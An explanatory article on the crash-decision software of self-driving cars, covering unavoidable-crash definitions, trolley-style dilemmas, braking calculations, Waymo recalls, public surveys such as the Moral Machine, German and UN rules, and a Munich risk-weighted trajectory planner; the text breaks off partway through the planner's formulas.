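# How the Crash Decisions of Self-Driving Cars Are Revised, Tested and Overseen

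## Unavoidable crashes and the software that handles them

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that steer, accelerate and brake when no human is driving. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs several thousand such cars as taxis in American cities. A self-driving car may face an unavoidable crash, a situation in which every manoeuvre still physically possible carries a substantial risk of injuring someone. Who bears that risk depends on the crash-decision software, meaning the parts of the driving software that determine what the car does when a collision is imminent, whether or not they form a separate module.

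*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) contrasts a human driver, who can decide how to crash in the moment, with an automated car, which follows logic that programmers wrote months or years earlier. Nobody can foresee every crash, so some of that logic will lead to bad outcomes. But engineers can study those outcomes and update the software in every car in a fleet, which no one can do with human drivers.

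### What makes a crash unavoidable

Goodall borrows a strict definition of an unavoidable crash from the roboticists Fraichard and Asama. A machine is in an "inevitable collision state" if it will collide whatever trajectory it takes, where a trajectory is a candidate path with a speed at each point. Goodall's example is a car waiting at a traffic signal with queued vehicles on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even perfect sensors and an instant reaction would not let the car avoid the collision.

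*Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) uses recorded traffic to compute whether a collision was unavoidable. Its method takes the recorded movements of all surrounding vehicles and searches for a trajectory that avoids every one of them within the friction circle, the limit on how hard tyres can brake and turn at the same time. If none exists, the collision was unavoidable from that moment. The test uses what the other drivers went on to do, which a car on the road can only forecast. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) use a simpler criterion in *ReactBench-AD*, a benchmark that edits pedestrians and parked cars into real driving scenes. They single out the cases in which even braking at 8 m/s² cannot prevent the collision. The two tests can disagree, because a car that cannot stop in time may still be able to steer clear.

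A crash can raise a moral question without passing either test. In another of Goodall's examples, a bus veers into the path of an automated car on a two-lane bridge. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but harms only its own occupants. It can hit the bus head-on, with moderate harm to both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which will probably cause a severe off-centre collision but will avoid a crash if the bus driver corrects in time. The choice is no easier even though a collision is not strictly inevitable.

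### From the trolley problem to the tunnel problem

Philosophers debated choices like this long before anyone had to program one. In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track on which five men are working to a track on which one man is. Most people think the driver may turn. As Hölzer (2025) summarises it in *Enter Technico*, Foot's explanation was that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help. The driver will break a duty not to harm either way, so he may choose the lesser harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson then replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. A bystander who does nothing fails to save five people but kills nobody, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he was permitted to pull it, but that nobody may push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, even though that would also kill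 one person to save five. She called the puzzle of why the two cases differ the "trolley problem". Philosophers have not agreed on an answer, and some thirty years later Thomson herself gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley.

Jason Millar, a philosopher then at Carleton University in Ottawa, applied the problem to a car in *An ethical dilemma*, published on Robohub in June 2014. His tunnel problem puts a passenger in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and blocks the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. He thought that most writers had skipped the second question, and he doubted that the designers had the authority to decide for everyone.

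Both stories shaped the debate that followed, including large surveys that asked the public whom a car should spare. Both also assume that the car knows for certain who is there and who will die under each option, which no car does. Hölzer, who works on automated driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz and wrote as a doctoral candidate, objects that most of the difficulty in practice is deciding how much moral weight to give probabilities and non-fatal injuries, both of which the tunnel problem leaves out.

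### From sensing to braking

A self-driving car has to build a description of the scene around it from sensor readings many times a second. In the conventional design, the software runs in stages. Perception software finds objects in the output of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and estimates each object's position and speed. Classification software labels each object, for example as a pedestrian, a car or a pole. Prediction software estimates where each will go next. The planner compares possible trajectories (the car's path and speed over the next few seconds) and picks one. Control software then turns that trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

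A fault at any stage of the driving software can lead to a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, recorded that Waymo's software could inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle. According to NHTSA, Waymo had updated all affected cars by January 2024. Theodoridis and colleagues found a fault at a later stage when they tested open research models, which are separate from the software of any car in service. Two of these, Nvidia's Alpamayo models, write out their reasoning as they drive. When shown a pedestrian edited into the road ahead, they usually mentioned the hazard in that reasoning but then mostly failed to avoid it.

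In the last second before a crash, a self-driving car's most reliable information is the position and speed of objects, because radar and lidar measure distance directly and radar also measures closing speed. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot always determine how many people are involved, for example when one person is standing behind another. The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024) lists shop mannequins, humanoid delivery robots and street advertisements with pictures of people as things that software may confuse with pedestrians. Hölzer judges that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status at all. Without reliable information about age, a car could not dependably follow a rule to spare the young over the old.

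A self-driving car can expose some people to more risk than others even though no one chose that and the software has no category for them. Children are harder for sensors to detect because they are smaller. A detector trained on few examples of a group misses members of that group more often, and engineers may never notice unless they break down their test results by body size or skin tone.

### A pedestrian 10 metres ahead

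A worked example shows what is left to decide in the last moment before a crash. A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead and stays there. The car can brake at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The square of its speed at impact is v² − 2as, where v is its speed before braking in metres per second, a is the deceleration and s is the distance over which it brakes.

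With immediate braking, that gives 192.9 − 160 = 32.9, and the square root is 5.7 m/s, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If the brakes act 0.2 s later, the car first covers 2.8 m at full speed, which leaves 7.2 m for braking, and it hits the pedestrian at about 32 km/h. The energy of the impact is proportional to the square of the speed, so the 0.2 s delay more than doubles it.

The same sum for slightly lower approach speeds comes out very differently:

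| Approach speed | Brakes act at once | Brakes act after 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | hits at 21 km/h | hits at 32 km/h |
| 45 km/h | stops after 9.8 m | hits at 22 km/h |
| 40 km/h | stops after 7.7 m | stops after 9.9 m |

At 40 km/h there is no crash, even with the delay. A car can slow from 50 to 40 km/h with about 1.4 s of gentle braking at 2 m/s², which a planner might well command when the car passes a row of parked vans or a school gate. Slowing down early protects the pedestrian more than anything the car can do once she is in the road.

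The car could also try to steer around the pedestrian. At 50 km/h it reaches her in 0.72 s. If it used all its grip for turning, it could in theory move about 2 m sideways in that time, enough to miss her. After a delay of 0.2 s it could move only about 1 m, which is probably too little if she is standing in front of the middle of the car. Swerving also uses grip that the car needs for braking, and it takes the car into a space where there may be a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle. Because the added risk of a swerve is uncertain, Hölzer argues that in crash scenarios a car should by default brake and stay in its lane until its system can estimate that risk reliably.

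A real collision in January 2026 had much the same structure. A child stepped out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo car. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it struck the child, while the company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that the child stood up at once, that Waymo later notified NHTSA of minor injuries, and that a federal investigation had begun. If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted well. But the formula above implies that with the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at 16 mph (26 km/h) would have stopped before reaching the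 child. Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in "this same situation", so it tests how well the driver reacts but not whether a careful driver would have passed the school more slowly.

### Whether such dilemmas occur

Some engineers think the whole discussion is misplaced. In *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article on the French motoring site Caradisiac, David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth. He says that engineers design a self-driving car never to get into a position where it cannot prevent the accident, and that a car keeping a safe speed and distance always has room to brake. The site's summary follows this claim with "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a related view from a Stanford researcher, who holds that applying the existing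 social contract around driving to automated vehicles essentially solves the trolley problem.

The braking example gives Twohig considerable support, since a modest reduction in speed prevented the crash. But a car with the same brakes and the same 0.2 s delay would have to pass every parked van in the city at no more than about 20 km/h to be able to stop for someone who steps out from behind one 3 m ahead. No taxi service drives like that, and few people would want it to. A low speed also doesn't help the car waiting at the traffic signal in Goodall's example.

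As fleets grow, the rarity of true dilemmas becomes a weaker reason to set them aside. A Waymo recall in June 2024 covered 672 vehicles, and one in July 2026 covered 3,871. Suppose each of those 3,871 cars drives 100 miles a day and a true dilemma occurs once every 50 million miles. A person driving 12,000 miles a year would face one about every four thousand years, but the fleet would face two or three a year, all handled by the same software.

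Ordinary driving distributes risk among road users throughout every trip, even though Twohig is probably right that a car will almost never face the tunnel problem as Millar wrote it. A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, and its software determines how much closer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) documents a case of this kind, in which cars drove at speed into closed freeway lanes, partly because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, describes self-driving cars as "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", such as whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to get round a puddle. Hölzer adds that a system that reduces total crashes may still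 shift harm from people inside cars to vulnerable road users, meaning pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle body around them.

### What is publicly known about cars in service

No manufacturer is publicly known to use a separate ethical module, a component that takes over when a crash is imminent and selects whom to hit. This is weak evidence that none exists, because companies publish little about their planning software. The public information suggests that trade-offs are spread throughout the ordinary driving software.

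In May 2024 an empty Waymo car pulling over in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, struck a wooden utility pole at 8 mph. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions that made such a collision possible, including that the perception system "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. So at least one car in service has scored objects by damage, and a low score could contribute to the car hitting an object. The report does not explain how the software calculates the score or suggest that the software ranks people this way.

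Elluswamy describes a different design at Tesla, in which one neural network converts sensor inputs into control commands and learns its values from recordings of human driving. Such a system may have no line of code or single number that an engineer could identify as the crash decision.

### Revisions and the cycle they belong to

A revision is any change to rules, weights, training data or learned models that can alter how the car behaves in a crash. A rule revision changes an explicit instruction or an order of priority. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* appears to describe one. After 12 traffic citations and no collisions, the company updated its software in November 2025 so that its cars would no longer give undue priority to keeping out of other vehicles' way. A weight revision changes a number that sets how much one consideration counts when the planner scores its trajectories.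 The Robot Report describes the 2024 update as a correction to the pole's damage score, which seems similar, though if a neural network produced the score, the engineers may have had to retrain it. A training-data revision changes the examples from which a network learns. Theodoridis and colleagues did this with a research model called ReCogDrive, which had been driving through the inserted pedestrians. After brief extra training on edited scenes, it braked hard for hazards, including objects it had never seen, and its normal driving was barely worse. A learned-model revision replaces the network itself or changes how it learns, even if the data stay the same. One release may combine several of these, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Waymo's 2024 remedy also included a new map, which is not a revision in this sense, although it can change where a car crashes.

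Self-driving software is revised in a cycle. Lawmakers, ethics bodies and companies set a target for how the car ought to behave, and engineers build it into the planner. Engineers then use crashes, near misses and unexpected behaviour on the road to propose a revision. They test the new version both on the situation that went wrong and on those the old version handled well. The company releases it, in some countries only with official approval, and monitors the fleet for further problems. Waymo's freeway recall of 2026 shows how fast the later steps can go. On April 20 the company's safety committee began reviewing incidents in Phoenix. It restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restriction after operational fixes. On May 18 seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the committee restricted freeway driving again. The company decided on a recall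 on June 8, began installing new software on June 16 and started to return cars to the freeway on June 25.

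## The laws, ethics codes and surveys that set the target

Before engineers can improve how a car handles an unavoidable crash, somebody has to decide what counts as an improvement. Surveys provide evidence of what the public would accept. Ethics commissions propose principles and give reasons for them. Legislatures and the UN body that writes vehicle regulations make a few of those principles binding, and manufacturers' engineers decide the rest. These steps don't always happen in this order. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, for example, published its rules in 2017, a year before the results of the largest survey appeared.

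### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine was a survey website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, covering about 40 million decisions made in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw 13 drawings of a self-driving car that was about to kill someone. The visitor had to pick who died by choosing whether the car stayed on course or swerved, with no other option.

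The two groups could differ in nine ways, and usually differed in several at once. They could be people or pets, many or few, young or old, fit or unfit, male or female, of high or low social status, passengers or pedestrians, crossing legally or illegally. They could also differ in whether the car had to swerve to save them. The researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature mattered when many vary together. The result for age, for example, is the probability that young characters were spared minus the probability that old ones were, averaged over the other features. A result of 0 means that age made no difference. If visitors spared the young 75% of the time and the old 25% of the time, the result would be 0.5.

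PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* lists three nearly universal preferences: sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Participants also tended to spare people who were crossing legally or had higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

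The strength of these preferences varied between countries, which the researchers sorted into three clusters. Respondents in the Western cluster (North America and much of Europe) were more inclined to let the car stay on course. Those in the Eastern cluster, which included many countries in East Asia and the Islamic world, had a weaker preference for sparing the young and a stronger one for sparing the law-abiding. Those in the Southern cluster (Latin America and countries with French influence) were more inclined to spare women, the young and the fit. Too few people in Africa took part for an African cluster to emerge. Hölzer asks whether respecting such differences would require a separate version of the software for each country.

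Visitors to a website are not a representative sample, and some of their answers would make poor policy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* quotes Goodall, who gave the bus-on-a-bridge example, objecting that some answers are unethical, "such as prioritizing dogs over criminals". The same article describes an earlier study of nearly 2,000 people by three members of the Moral Machine team. Participants thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put the occupants first.

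### An option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the forced choice had produced some of these preferences. They asked roughly 2,350 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, taking one feature at a time. About half had to choose which of two groups to kill, while the rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally.

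When respondents had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, which suggests that the simpler questionnaire measured much the same thing. When equal treatment was offered as a third answer, most people chose it on nearly every question. On gender, 87.7% chose to save women when given two answers, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when given three. According to Hölzer, the share who wanted to save the higher-status person fell from 79.7% to 12.7% with the third answer available.

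Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), objected that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not. Describing the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately would have been just as accurate, and fewer people would have liked it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, their third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status, but Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording therefore explains part of the result, though clearly not all of it.

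Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After the 13 scenarios, visitors could set a slider for each feature, with the midpoint meaning that the feature should not count. Among 585,531 users, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, staying on course, and status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios. It was not the most common setting for age, lawfulness, number or species. This is some evidence that the preference for the young is real, but the sliders started from an estimate of each user's preferences based on their earlier answers. Someone who had just spared several children would have had to move the age slider back to the middle to say that age should not matter.

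### The disputed 81.6%

It is hard to establish how many people want a car to save the larger group. In a 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas, the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair cite Bigman and Gray as finding that 81.6% of participants wanted to save as many lives as possible and only 17.9% chose equal treatment. They call the preference for the larger group perhaps the most important finding of their book. Hölzer thinks they may have reversed the numbers. He reads the paper's supplement as showing that 81.6% of participants in the second study chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives.

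Bigman and Gray did not print either percentage in their article, so its text cannot prove which way round they go, but the results they did print fit the book better. According to Awad and colleagues, who cite both tables in the supplement, equal treatment was the most frequent answer to every question except the one about many versus few. If Hölzer is right, opinion on that question must have shifted to more than four-fifths in favour of equality in the second study. Yet Bigman and Gray wrote that the "only substantial departure" from their first study concerned lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. A shift on numbers would have been a larger departure, and it would have run against the general effect of the new wording, which made equal treatment less popular. Hölzer may have found a mislabelled table, but it is more likely that most participants did want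 to save the larger group. The exact share is less certain than the book implies.

### Why equal treatment does not tell a car what to do

The principle "treat them equally" doesn't determine whom a car should hit when it must hit either a man or a woman. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that what people want is better described as impartiality, which they define, following the philosopher Bernard Gert, as keeping certain considerations out of a decision. Impartiality rules out choosing by gender, but the car still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit. It could choose at random, alternate from one crash to the next, or stay on course; all three rules are impartial, but the choice among them can change who dies.

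They tested this on 102 people, who read about a car that had to run over one of two individuals. The third answer always spelled out one of the three rules, including who would die under it. Participants chose the impartial answer 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. The share who chose it also depended heavily on which feature was at stake:

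| Feature to ignore | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

When the answer stated plainly what would happen, 59% preferred to save the child over the elderly person. The sample is small, but the gap on age is too wide to be due to chance alone, and Paulo and colleagues attribute it mainly to the wording. A legislator could safely conclude from these studies that the public would reject a car that chose by gender or status, but public opinion on age is not settled.

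Even a popular rule can lead to a very bad outcome. Paulo and colleagues describe a car heading for a mother and her child. Staying on course kills both, swerving one way kills only the child, and swerving the other way kills only the mother. A sensible rule would first exclude staying on course and then choose at random between the two swerves, so an engineer may need to combine several rules and specify their order.

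### What the ethics codes recommend

The German ethics commission dealt with unavoidable harm in three of its twenty rules. Protecting human life comes first, so a car should accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to a person. Decisions between one life and another depend on the particular situation, and the commission thought nobody could standardise them or program them in a way beyond ethical question. Its ninth rule prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

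The ninth rule also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, yet it allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. One way to reconcile these seemingly contradictory positions is to consider when the choice is made. A rule written years in advance, when nobody knows who will be in front of the car, can lower the risk to everyone. Choosing one identified person to die for five others is a different act, even if the car's movements are exactly the same. The commission added that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who are not involved, which seems to protect someone on the pavement from a car that swerves to save its passengers.

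In 2020, by contrast, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission thought that regulating a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash may be impossible. It would instead accept that behaviour as ethical if it resulted from how the car distributes risk all the time, provided that the car was designed to improve road safety and equality between categories of road users. Engineers would then have to design for the whole trip, including how much room the car leaves a cyclist, rather than just the last second before a crash.

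China published ethics guidance on automated driving in 2025. That December, Chen and Liu (2025), two legal scholars at Nankai University, still saw no consensus on which rule should apply when either a passenger or a pedestrian will die. In *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving*, a preprint that has not passed peer review, they argue that humans must keep the final decision in such cases because a death cannot be reversed. They compare these cases to China's death penalty, where every sentence goes through an additional review.

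Chen and Liu borrow the idea of meaningful human control from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it requires an operator to understand the situation, have time to think about it and be able to call off the attack. In the earlier example, the car reached a pedestrian 10 m ahead in 0.72 s, which is too little time for a passenger or remote operator to meet any of those conditions. Human control can then only mean that people decide beforehand how the car will respond, and Chen and Liu themselves say that the response has to be programmed in advance and disclosed to regulators and users. This leaves the question of which response those people should choose.

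### What German law and UN Regulation 157 require

Germany put part of its commission's advice into law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act covers cars that can drive without a human driver in approved areas. According to Hölzer, such a car needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider how important each interest is, with human life as the highest priority. If every option harms human life, it may not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

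Under the three requirements, the car should hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, and it may not prefer a child to an old man because of their ages. None of the requirements covers how many people would be hit. Reducing harm seems to favour hitting one person rather than five, and the number of people is not obviously a personal characteristic, but the commission's objection to offsetting victims weighs against choosing by number.

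UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on their own but can ask a human to take over, and it is binding in the European Union. In the 2022 text that Hölzer cites (later amendments may read differently), a car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision only under three conditions:

1. The manoeuvre is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking.
2. It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
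3. It does not force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably.

The regulation specifies when a car may swerve but does not rank possible victims. Hölzer argues that it still shares the German act's aim of minimising harm, because a system cannot know that a swerve reduces harm unless it can foresee the result. He thinks the legal difference between the two types of car hardly matters at this point, since asking a human to take over a moment before impact is useless.

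The two rules seem to conflict in at least one case. Suppose a car cannot stop for a pedestrian but can swerve and scrape an empty parked car at low speed. Section 1e puts the pedestrian's life above damage to the cars, so it favours the swerve. Read literally, the second condition of Regulation 157 forbids the swerve because it would cause a collision with another vehicle. The condition makes no exception for choosing a minor collision over a fatal one. The reason may be that officials can check "causes no collision" much more easily than "causes a less serious one".

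Neither rule applies to Waymo's taxis in American cities. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) states that the European Union's AI Act increasingly requires transparency, human oversight and accountability but does not prescribe moral rules about what a car should do.

### Whether the car should simply brake

Hölzer argues that a car should brake by default because a swerve is legitimate only if the system can reliably estimate the risk it adds. He says current systems often cannot, because other road users, some of them undetected, may react unpredictably, whereas braking adds no further risks of this kind. As supporting reasons, he adds that most dilemmas on the road will begin with somebody breaking the law, and that a car that brakes in its lane interferes least with what was going to happen anyway.

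Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz and states that his views are not necessarily the company's. The proposal would suit a carmaker because braking is simpler to build and test than swerving, and a company whose cars never swerve would not have to explain why one swerved into a bystander. His employment is a reason to check the premises carefully, but it does not make them false.

The first premise is stronger than the comparison requires. To prefer a swerve on grounds of harm, a system only has to know that swerving is less dangerous than braking. Suppose that braking is certain to hit a pedestrian, while swerving will miss her but may hit a cyclist the sensors have not detected. If hitting the cyclist would be four times as harmful, swerving has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that a cyclist is there is below 25%. An estimate of "somewhere between 1% and 10%" is therefore good enough.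 A more precise estimate would matter only if the expected harms of the two options were close. Hölzer has a better objection when he asks how much harm a car may cause to innocent people in the next lane. The cyclist had no part in the emergency, and on the German commission's view that may rule out putting her at risk to reduce the total harm. This objection concerns fairness to bystanders, so it would hold even if the car's estimates were perfect.

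The reliability of those estimates depends on where the car would go. Hölzer is convincing about leaving the road, where the car may meet loose ground, roll over or hit an obstacle it never classified. A shift of half a metre within the lane is much easier to assess, and so is a move into a lane that lidar shows is empty for 100 m. He cites no measurements of how often systems misjudge either kind of manoeuvre, so his second premise is plausible for some swerves and unproven for others.

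The third premise is the weakest. Hard braking has risks of its own, above all from whoever is driving behind. More importantly, braking often makes the outcome predictable because it makes the collision certain. How much this costs depends on speed. A car travelling at speed v with available grip a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. If it uses all of its grip to turn instead, it moves sideways by a distance w after travelling about v√(2w/a). With a = 8 m/s², as in the earlier example, and an obstacle that the car can clear by moving 2 m sideways:

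| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to steer clear |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.3 m | 5.9 m |
| 50 km/h | 12.1 m | 9.8 m |
| 100 km/h | 48.2 m | 19.6 m |
| 130 km/h | 81.5 m | 25.5 m |

Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed and steering distance only in proportion to it, so above about 41 km/h steering needs less room. On a wet road with half the grip, that threshold falls to about 29 km/h. These figures are too favourable to steering, because a real car takes time to begin turning and needs room to straighten up afterwards. But at motorway speeds steering still needs far less room than braking. If someone is standing in the lane 40 m ahead of a car doing 100 km/h, the car will still hit them at about 41 km/h under full braking, but it could steer past them if the lane beside it is empty. The braking default is therefore most harmful on motorways, where Regulation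 157, the rule closest to it, mainly applies.

The public does care about lawfulness. Sparing the law-abiding was a strong preference in the Moral Machine, and a small majority of Bigman and Gray's second sample still chose it when they could have chosen equal treatment. But a rule that always brakes in the lane puts the risk on whoever is in front, whether or not they broke the law. That person may be a cyclist whom somebody else has knocked over, or a child too young to be blamed. The appeal to non-interference fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that staying on course was the most popular impartial rule. In their survey, though, one person died whichever way the car went, so it provides little evidence about cases where a swerve would save everyone, or where braking hits five people and swerving hits one.

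A narrower rule still holds, which is that a car should not try to avoid a crash by leaving the road or entering a space its sensors cannot check. At high speed, when the sensors show that the space beside the car is clear, braking alone will often be worse than swerving. Regulation 157 already permits swerving in that case. Hölzer could accept this too, because he calls braking a default and ties it to the present limits of the technology. The disagreement would then be about how much proof a car needs before it swerves.

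### What an engineer still has to decide

Suppose that one trajectory has a 60% chance of giving a pedestrian a minor injury and another has a 1% chance of killing a cyclist. If risk is probability multiplied by harm, the two are equally risky when a death counts as much as 60 minor injuries. The car should take the first trajectory if a death counts for more than that and the second if it counts for less, but none of the laws and codes described above specifies how much a death should count.

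The rule that "human life has the highest priority" is unworkable if taken literally, because almost every manoeuvre carries some tiny chance of killing someone. If any difference in that chance outweighed any number of injuries, the planner would accept a near-certain broken leg to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death. Few people drive that way or would want a car to. The priority therefore has to be a matter of degree, and the German act does not specify how much priority to give life over injury.

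Regulation 157's phrase "at least as safe" for occupants and other road users is also ambiguous, because it could apply to all of them together or to each of them separately. A swerve that lowers the total risk may raise it for one cyclist, so the second reading would forbid many swerves that the first allows. The EU experts' call for equality between categories of road users gives the cyclist some protection, but it does not set a number that a planner could use.

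The ban on personal characteristics seems the easiest part to program. Bigman and Gray note that a car can value people equally by ignoring or failing to detect their age, gender and class. But age also matters for predicting injuries, because an 80-year-old is more likely than a 30-year-old to die from the same impact. A planner that ignores age will assume an average body and underestimate the danger to the older person, so it will give her less room than a planner that takes age into account. The wording of section 1e does not make clear whether using age this way counts as weighting people by a personal characteristic. Ignoring such characteristics also does not help the groups whom the sensors detect less well, and Hölzer wants policymakers to say how much of that inequality they will accept.

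An exchange rate between deaths and injuries is a single number that a planner could easily apply, so *According to Whose Morals?* goes too far in concluding that moral preferences cannot be translated into a formal specification at all. The hard part is getting someone with the authority to choose the number. Meanwhile, any software that picks an injury over a small chance of a death, or the reverse, has in effect set a rate, even if no engineer wrote it down.

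## Planners that weigh risk by written formulas

Some researchers have built planners that compare risks with written formulas, so that anyone can read the numbers, change one and work out what the car would do. The best-known example comes from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) combines five ethical principles in a single planner. TUM (2023) announced it as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of making an either/or choice.

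The planner drives simulated cars, and no manufacturer has publicly said it uses the planner. Its formulas appear in a preprint by Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Geisslinger's dissertation (2024), *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeats them with one important correction.

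### A risk for each person on each trajectory

The planner generates many candidate trajectories from the car's current position and speed. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user nearby, including the people in the car. It then picks one trajectory, follows it for one time step and starts again.

The planner uses a neural network to forecast where each road user will be at each moment, as a bell-shaped spread of positions around the most likely path. It estimates the probability of a collision by calculating how much of that spread the car's body would overlap. This accounts for uncertainty about where people will go next, but not for the chance that the sensors have put someone in the wrong place or missed them.

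Harm is a number from 0 to 1 that depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A, hit by road user B, the change is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × (relative speed at impact)

where m_A and m_B are the two masses. In the earlier example, a braking car hit a pedestrian at 21 km/h. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the pedestrian 75 kg, her speed changes by about 20 km/h and the car's by less than 1 km/h. The planner converts Δv into harm with an S-shaped curve, H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)), in which c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the blow. Geisslinger fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The records made a hit on the driver's side look worse than the same hit on the other side, simply because somebody is always sitting in the driver's seat. He removed this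 bias by giving both sides the same values.

H is the probability that the person suffers an injury of level 3 (serious) or higher on a standard medical scale that runs up to 6. Geisslinger and colleagues write that they deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But treating all injuries from level 3 upwards alike is itself a judgement, because two crashes with the same chance of serious injury get the same score even if one is much more likely to kill. In practice, the chances of serious injury and death tend to rise together with Δv, which limits the error.

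The probability of hitting someone and the harm a collision would cause both vary along a trajectory. The planner multiplies the two at each moment and uses the highest product as that person's risk. The harm model does not use age or gender, in line with the legal ban on weighting people by personal characteristics.

### A limit on acceptable risk

Before comparing scores, the planner sorts the trajectories into four validity levels that Geisslinger and colleagues define. The lowest level contains trajectories that the car cannot physically drive. The second contains those that lead to a collision, and the third contains those that avoid a collision but exceed a fixed limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The highest level contains the valid trajectories. The planner chooses only from the highest non-empty level.

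If there are valid trajectories, the cost function adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. If there are none, the planner counts only risk, so when a crash is unavoidable it never chooses a trajectory with a worse injury to save time.

Geisslinger shows the effect of the limit in a simulation where the car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the car overtakes, because in the planner's calculation the progress lost by staying behind the scooter outweighs the danger of overtaking. With a limit of 0.0000001, the car stays behind, even though it has no rule about when to overtake. The limit only works if the planner looks far enough ahead. When Geisslinger shortened the planning horizon from two seconds to one, the planner could no longer assess the danger of overtaking properly, so a car might start a manoeuvre before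 the risk became visible.

Geisslinger and colleagues want society to agree on the limit and do not recommend a value for general use. They point out that authorities already set such limits implicitly, for instance through urban speed limits.

### How the planner adds up risk

Within a validity level, the planner needs to turn several people's risks into one score. It uses a weighted sum of terms, of which three can apply to any crash:

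- J_B is the average risk of all n road users, (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle, and it favours the trajectory with the lowest total risk.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every possible pair. It favours an equal distribution.
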